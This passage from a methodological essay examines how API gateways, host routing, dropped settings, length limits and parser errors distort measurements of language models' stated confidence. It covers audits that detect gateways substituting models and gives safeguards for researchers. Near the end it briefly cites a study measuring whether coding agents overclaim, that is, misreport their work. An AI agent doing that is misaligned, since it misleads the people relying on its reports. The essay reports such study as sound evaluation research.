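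This weakens the argument that confidence stated after an answer must be more informative than a forecast made beforehand. A model's own unfinished work may raise its confidence that the solution is right. Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before. A customer with a long-running agent has reason to test the confidence figure at the stage where it will be used, because a good test result at the first step doesn't guarantee one at the last.

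### How the task changes the value of confidence

The same AUROC can be useful on one task and nearly worthless on another, because AUROC does not measure how often the model is right. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an answer is worth checking when its chance of error is above one in eight. Suppose also that confidence is perfectly calibrated, has an AUROC of 0.7, and is derived from a score that follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. A reviewer then needs to check only about 5% of answers if the model is right 95% of the time, but more than 99% if it is right half the time.

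Several of the tasks above are in the second situation. Claude got about half of the ultrasound cases right, and Gemini got fewer than half of the clicks right on each set. At this level of accuracy, only a very strong signal would let a customer skip many checks. Real confidence figures are also imperfectly calibrated, and they tend to be most inflated on hard tasks.

Frequent errors make it easier to measure how well stated confidence predicts them. A hospital or software company whose model often fails could therefore learn within a few hundred graded cases whether the model's stated confidence is useful, while one whose model rarely fails would need thousands.

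Grading those cases is easy for some tasks and impossible for others. Software can check whether a click landed on a button or a program passes its tests. But the customer can run the same check once the work is done, so the model's confidence matters mainly before an expensive attempt or an irreversible click. The ultrasound quizzes have official answers, but confirming a new patient's diagnosis may take further tests. When the task is to judge executives' integrity from an earnings call, the only answer key may be the opinions of trained readers, who can disagree. A researcher would most want a reliable confidence figure for this kind of task, where it is also hardest to check.

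## Comparing providers through one gateway

To compare providers fairly, a researcher has to ask every model the same question under the same conditions. Many researchers use a gateway, a service that passes requests to many developers' models through one interface and one account, so they don't have to write separate code for each developer. Cacioli ran all 33 models in his MMLU study through Kaggle Benchmarks, a platform for testing models, and other researchers use OpenRouter, a commercial gateway. But identical requests can reach two models in different forms, so a measured difference between providers may come partly from what happens between the researcher's code and the model.

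### The path of one request

When the code sends a multiple-choice question, a request for a percentage, a model name and a temperature of 0, the gateway has to choose a host, the company whose computers run the model. An open-weight model can have many hosts because anyone can download it. The choice matters less for a closed model, which is hosted only by its developer and any cloud companies the developer allows to sell it.

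According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* as of November 2026, the gateway picks a host at random for each request. The odds depend on recent measurements of price, speed and reliability, and can change within minutes. Hosts far behind on these measures still get a small share of requests, but a host that fails or rejects requests far more often than the others gets none until it recovers. Two consecutive questions to the same model can therefore go to different companies, which may run it at different numerical precisions. Storing weights at lower precision, called quantization, saves memory but can change the output.

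The routing rule has also changed. *How OpenRouter Model Routing Works*, an unofficial guide, describes what seems to be an earlier version, which divided requests among hosts in inverse proportion to the square of their prices. If two hosts were equally reliable and one charged twice as much, the more expensive one would have received 20% of the requests. A study that used the default routing under the old rule may therefore have tested a different mix of hosts than the same code would reach today.

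If a request fails, OpenRouter by default tries another host. Follow-up messages in a conversation stay with the same host only while it still has the earlier text cached. If an experiment gets the answer first and asks for confidence in a second message, that message could go to a different host after a failure or a long pause, and the new host would rate an answer it had not produced.

A request can also name several models as alternatives. One of OpenRouter's examples lists a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model, and the question goes to whichever is fastest at that moment. This may suit an app that needs quick replies, but it would ruin a comparison of the three models.

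#### Settings

A host may not support every setting in the request. According to an older copy of OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, such hosts could still receive the request and would ignore the settings they did not recognize. The researcher can exclude these hosts by turning on `require_parameters`, which is off by default in both the older copy and the current version.

Other routing software treats unsupported settings differently. According to LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params*, the library stops with an error unless the user tells it to drop them. LangWatch, another gateway, translates a setting where it can. If a setting has no equivalent, LangWatch drops it with a notice if it is minor, but refuses the request if dropping it would visibly change the result. A temperature of 0 could therefore take effect, be dropped or cause an error, depending on the software and the model.

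Leaving out the temperature doesn't make the models comparable either. OpenRouter passes the request on without it, and each host applies its own default. According to OpenRouter's *Parameters*, which appears to be an older version of the documentation, the gateway instead fills in 1.0. Defaults also vary between models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, gives a default of 1.0 for Kimi K2.6 in *Benchmark best practice* and warns that recommended temperatures differ between model families.

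Reasoning effort is harder to equalize. The *OpenRouter Adapter Reference* documents a third-party program for calling the gateway. The program has a single effort setting for all models, from "none" to "high", but the same setting may produce a few hundred tokens of reasoning from one model and many thousands from another. Effort can also depend on which interface a researcher uses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* documents the institute's evaluation tool, which can call OpenAI's models through an older or a newer interface. On the older one, GPT-6 Luna can call functions only with reasoning off, so a researcher who used function calls there to get neatly formatted answers would be testing the model without reasoning.

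#### Added instructions and filters

Software between the researcher and the model may add instructions to the prompt that the researcher might never see. An instruction to be helpful and decisive, for example, could directly affect the confidence the model states. Developers' own apps and coding tools usually include long instructions, so a model may state different confidence there than through an API.

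A gateway or host can also screen requests. For instance, the GLM-5.2 (open-weight) record in Nous Research's model catalogue has a field for whether requests are moderated, set to false. If a filter blocked toxicology questions for only one provider, the blocks would look like refusals by the model, and the scoring rule for refusals would raise or lower that provider's calibration score.

#### Length limits and timeouts

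Most templates put the confidence figure last, so it is the first thing lost if a length limit cuts off the reply. A reasoning model can also reach the limit before it writes any answer. Both problems are more likely on hard questions, which tend to need more reasoning.

In a hypothetical example, a model states 95% confidence on each of 1,000 questions. It gets 95% of the 900 easy ones right and 50% of the 100 hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 90.5% and its confidence gap is 4.5 points. If the host's length limit removes half the hard questions, accuracy on the remaining 950 questions is 92.6% and the gap falls to 2.4 points. The model then looks better calibrated because some of its least reliable answers were cut off.

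Timeouts can have the same effect when the slow replies are to hard questions. If the code counts a timeout as a wrong answer, the model instead looks worse than it is.

In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) tested models inside a chat tool that helps scientists write data-processing workflows, a different kind of gateway from OpenRouter. They recorded 82 faults in the surrounding software that could have changed a score, and 41 of these at first looked like model failures. In one case, the test program ended a trial early because it did not recognize a question from Claude. After a fix, Claude's score on that task rose from 0.179 to 0.971.

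### Audits of commercial gateways

A gateway could also send the request to a different model from the one the customer chose. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten unnamed commercial gateways for this with a method they call GateScope.

They first asked 24 models 55 questions, 12 times each, through the developers' own services. The questions covered mathematics, science, geography and recent events, and the prompt required a list of reasoning steps and a final answer in a fixed format. For each model, they trained a program to recognize its replies from features such as the number of steps, the reply's length and whether the answer was right. The programs were highly accurate on official replies, with an average F1 score of 0.968 out of 1.

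They then asked the same questions through the gateways, five times each, which gave 275 replies per model. The table shows the share of replies that the program recognized as coming from the advertised model.

| | Official service | Gateways offering it | Lowest | Highest | Gateways below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 10 | 46.9% | 95.3% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 97.1% | 9 | 13.1% | 97.1% | 4 |
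| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 6 | 54.9% | 96.0% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.1% | 6 | 58.2% | 97.1% | 3 |

Some gateways match the official services almost exactly, and others score far lower. The gateway that scored 13.1% on GPT-5 probably served something else most of the time. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret, because a lower length limit or an added instruction could make a genuine reply shorter or differently formatted, and the program might then fail to recognize it. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 40% of requests went to another model. Changes to the length limit or instructions would still be a problem for a study of confidence, since the same model would behave differently through the gateway than through the official service.

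Lin and colleagues also tested for lost context with a 25-turn conversation. The user gives the model an identity and states a preference, changes the preference halfway through, and tests the model's recall at turns 10, 24 and 25. On OpenAI's service, GPT-4o passed all three checks in all five runs. Through one gateway, it passed the check at turn 10 in three runs, at turn 24 in one, and at turn 25 in two. That gateway also returned four different system fingerprints, while OpenAI's service returned one. These codes usually change when the model behind the interface changes.

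They suggest that this gateway switched models or silently dropped part of the conversation, but their data don't show which. Forgetting alone is weak evidence of either, since GPT-4o mini failed most of the late checks on OpenAI's own service. Dropped context is unlikely to matter for a single short question, but it could matter a great deal in long agent tasks like those Barkan and colleagues used. An agent that had lost the record of its early failures would have less reason to doubt that it would succeed.

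#### Partial substitution

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents an audit called IRIS that can also detect a gateway that replaces the model on only some requests. It repeatedly prompts the model for short random strings, such as eight digits. Language models are poor at randomness, and each is biased in its own way, for example toward certain digits. If only some of the strings don't fit the advertised model, their share gives an estimate of how many requests went to a different one.

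IRIS was tested on replies from 17 models, collected through OpenRouter and mixed in known proportions. The mixtures simulate a dishonest gateway and are not evidence that OpenRouter is one. When 30% of the replies came from another model, IRIS detected the mixture 85% of the time with 80 requests, a rate that covers 218 of the 272 pairs of models. It raised a false alarm in 1.7% of honest cases. The other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because the two models were closely related, as in the GPT-4 family. A gateway trying to save money might well substitute a cheaper model from the same family.

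They also tested real hosts by sending requests for one open-weight model to several companies through OpenRouter. IRIS could distinguish 14 of the 15 pairs of hosts, which the group attributes to quantization and differences in the low-level software that runs the model. The result shows only that the hosts' replies differ measurably, not that any host is doing something wrong. Stated confidence may differ much less between hosts than random strings do.

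IRIS is not meant to detect changes in temperature or reasoning effort. A gateway could pass the audit while running the right model with too little reasoning, which could affect the model's stated confidence as much as substituting a different model would.

The worst results come from unofficial resellers. Zhang and colleagues cite another 2026 audit, *Real Money, Fake Models*, in which about 46% of the services tested failed an identity check. One service sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model. Together, the audits are good evidence that substitution happens in this market, but they do not show how often it happens on any particular gateway. A gateway that passed in the summer could also have changed since.

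### Missing confidence figures in the MMLU study

The largest known error in a confidence study run through a shared platform came from the researcher's own code. Cacioli's parser first looked for the word "Confidence:" followed by a number. If that failed, it took the first whole number from 0 to 100 in the reply, and if there was none, it entered 50. It entered 50 for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 replies, but for only five replies from all the other models combined. These substituted values lowered GPT-oss-120B's AUROC from 0.800 to 0.530.

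In the first version of the study, Cacioli described the model's low AUROC and unusually variable confidence as a distinct kind of failure.

The fall to 0.530 is what one would expect from the inserted values alone. Suppose that a share m of the figures is missing, that right and wrong answers are equally likely to lack one, and that the inserted value is lower than every genuine figure. Of all the pairs of one right and one wrong answer, a share (1 − m)² have two genuine figures, and these pairs give the model's true AUROC, A. If both figures are missing, the pair is a tie. If only one is missing, the comparison favors the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. All the pairs with a missing figure therefore average ½, and the measured value is

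AUROC = ½ + (1 − m)²(A − ½)

With 65.3% of the figures missing and a true AUROC of 0.800, this gives 0.536, close to the 0.530 in the first version. The assumption about right and wrong answers is reasonable, since GPT-oss-120B's accuracy was 90.0% on replies without a figure and 89.6% on the others. Even if only 10% of the figures were missing, an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to 0.74.

Measured calibration would be wrong too. A perfectly calibrated model that gets 90% of its answers right states 90% confidence on average. If a parser entered 50 for 65.3% of the model's replies, its average confidence would appear to be 64%, and it would look underconfident by 26 points.

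The corrected AUROC also calls for some caution. The 518 replies with a genuine figure contain only 54 errors, and they are not a random sample, because the share of missing figures ranged from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall.

Cacioli does not establish why the figures were missing. The answers arrived, so the model may have stopped after giving the letter, or a step in the routing may have removed the text after it. The smaller GPT-oss-20B gave usable figures for all 1,500 questions with the same template on the same platform.

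Before the correction, GPT-oss-20B scored far higher than the larger GPT-oss model, and Cacioli inferred that how a model is trained matters more than its size. He withdrew this claim in the second version, where the two models score almost the same.

#### Reasoning in the reply

The parser also recorded the wrong confidence for some answers from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model whose replies included its reasoning. It took the first "Confidence:" in each reply, which was sometimes a provisional figure from the middle of the reasoning. On 82 questions this differed from the final figure, averaging 82.0% instead of 87.4%. The effect on AUROC was tiny (0.769 instead of 0.766), but the same model and parser could give different results on a route that returns the reasoning separately, because the parser would then see only the final figure.

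#### Timeouts

Platform timeouts left 12 of the 33 runs incomplete. GLM-5's run ended with 598 questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro's with 981. The losses were uneven between providers, with none of the eight Claude models missing more than two questions and four of the seven Gemini models missing between 135 and 519.

Cacioli checked whether the missing questions came disproportionately from certain subjects. Among the runs that timed out, this was true only for the open-weight Gemma 3 12B. That is reassuring, but the missing questions could still be harder than others in the same subject. They might be if individual calls timed out because the model was slow to reply, but should not be if the whole run stopped at some point.

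### What a partial substitution does to the results

Another invented example shows how a changed route can look like a property of the model. A model gets 90% of its answers right and states 92% on average, so its confidence gap is 0.02. A gateway sends 20% of the calls to a substitute, which gets 70% right and states 95%. The researcher, who knows nothing of this, measures

accuracy = 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86

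confidence = 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.926

The measured gap is 0.066, more than three times the true gap. Another provider's model with a true gap of 0.05 would appear better calibrated, though it is worse.

The researcher would have trouble noticing this from the results. On 200 questions, the accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a drop from 90% to 86% could easily be chance. Average confidence also hardly changes.

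Mixing the two models' answers can raise or lower discrimination. Suppose each model states its own fixed figure on every question, so that each has an AUROC of 0.5. If the weaker substitute states the higher figure, 95%, answers with that figure are more often wrong, and the mixture's AUROC falls to 0.37. If the substitute states 85% instead, the AUROC rises to 0.63. Stated confidence would then seem to predict errors, although it would differ only according to which model had answered.

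### What a comparison through a gateway can establish

A study run through a gateway measures how a model and a route perform together. Its results are the most relevant available for customers who use the same gateway with the same settings, but customers who buy directly from the developer may get different results.

Such a study can also measure how the wording of a prompt affects a single model, as long as the route stays the same for every wording. In the example above, suppose the researcher runs one template on Monday, when every call reaches the right model, and another on Tuesday, when 20% of calls go to the substitute. The confidence gap rises from 0.02 to 0.066, so the second template seems to make the model more overconfident even if the wording has no effect.

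The researcher can interleave the calls, putting each question to the model under every template within a short time and in random order, so that changes in the route affect all the templates about equally. The average gap may still be wrong, but the difference between templates is much more reliable, though it could still mislead if the substitute model responds to the wording differently from the real one.

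A gateway study cannot show that a difference between model families comes from how their developers trained them. Reasoning effort alone can change the result by more than the difference between the providers' best models, as it did for GPT-5 in *Confidence Bench*. If a gateway defaulted to low effort for one family and standard effort for another, the ranking could reflect those defaults.

Calling each developer's API directly removes the gateway but leaves the developer's own default settings, filters and hidden instructions in place. Researchers can control all of these by running an open-weight model on their own computers, but outsiders can't do that with a closed model. A difference in stated confidence between Claude and GPT is therefore a difference between two products, and training is one of several likely causes.

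### Safeguards

Most of these problems are cheap to prevent or at least to detect. On OpenRouter, a researcher can restrict each request to one host with a few lines:

```
"provider": {
  "only": ["[host]"],
  "allow_fallbacks": false,
  "require_parameters": true
}
```

With fallbacks off, a request fails instead of going to another host if the chosen one can't serve it, as the documentation for Genkit's *OpenRouter plugin* also notes. The last line excludes hosts that don't support every setting in the request. For open-weight models, another option limits the choice to hosts that run the model at a given numerical precision. Pinning a host causes more failed requests, so the code should retry later with the same host. The host can still change its software or settings during the study.

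In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied whether coding agents report their work honestly. They ran the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B through two pinned OpenRouter hosts each, with ten runs per task on each host. They pooled the results, but using two hosts also makes it possible to check whether a finding depends on the host. For closed models they used the developers' own coding tools, which are closer to what customers use, but the comparison then includes each tool's instructions as well as the model.

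#### Logs

For every call, the researcher should record the time, the settings, the model and host named in the reply, the number of tokens, the reason the reply ended and the system fingerprint if there is one. A dishonest gateway could falsify some of these, but the record would show changes the gateway didn't hide. If the fingerprint changed partway through a run, the researcher would have reason to compare the results before and after the change. Models can also disappear from their hosts during a study, as did two of the 21 open-weight models that Thareja and colleagues tested.

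The logs on a hosted platform may contain less. Kaggle says its models are available through its own backend, and a copy of the instructions for its command-line tool shows that calls go through a proxy, an intermediate server. Researchers can download the outputs and logs of each run. Cacioli's paper names the platform but not the host behind each model, so a reader can't tell whether calls to two models from one family took the same route.

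#### Repeating part of the study directly

The strongest check for a closed model is to send some of the questions straight to the developer, with the same prompt and settings, and compare the results. The number of questions needed depends on how large a discrepancy would matter. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for comparing two sets of results on the same questions. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% significance level, it is approximately

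N = (2.8 × σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences on individual questions.

In the substitution example, the gateway raised the confidence gap by 0.046. If one route answers correctly and the other incorrectly on 10% of the questions, and their stated confidence hardly differs, σ is about 0.32 and detecting that increase takes roughly 370 questions. Detecting a discrepancy of 0.02 would take nearly 2,000. A spot check of 50 questions can reveal a broken parser or a completely different model, but it would probably miss a partial substitution.

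The researcher also needs to repeat the gateway run, as in a comparison of prompt templates. If the direct and gateway results differ no more than the two gateway runs differ from each other, there is no sign of a problem with the gateway route.

An audit such as IRIS is cheaper to add because its requests and replies are only a few tokens long. However, it needs samples from a trusted source to compare against, and for a closed model that means calling the developer directly anyway.

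#### Raw replies and missing data

Cacioli's error was discovered because he had kept the raw replies and counted how often the parser fell back on each rule. He recommends that researchers report these counts for each model and exclude inserted values from the analysis. Keeping the full text also lets others regrade the replies with a better parser, which is much cheaper than repeating the calls and may be the only option once a developer has withdrawn a model.

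The report should give separate counts of each model's refusals, timeouts, cut-off texts and answers without a confidence figure, since these have different causes. It should also state which calls the researchers repeated. Smyth and colleagues state in their paper that they reran eight open-weight runs that had initially produced no report, using the same pinned hosts.

A researcher can bound the effect of missing replies by counting them all as wrong, then all as right. If a model is right on 90% of 950 usable replies and another 50 are missing, its accuracy on all 1,000 questions is between 85.5% and 90.5%. A two-point difference between providers would then be weak evidence that one is more accurate, unless the researcher can recover the missing replies or show that the unanswered questions are no harder than the others.
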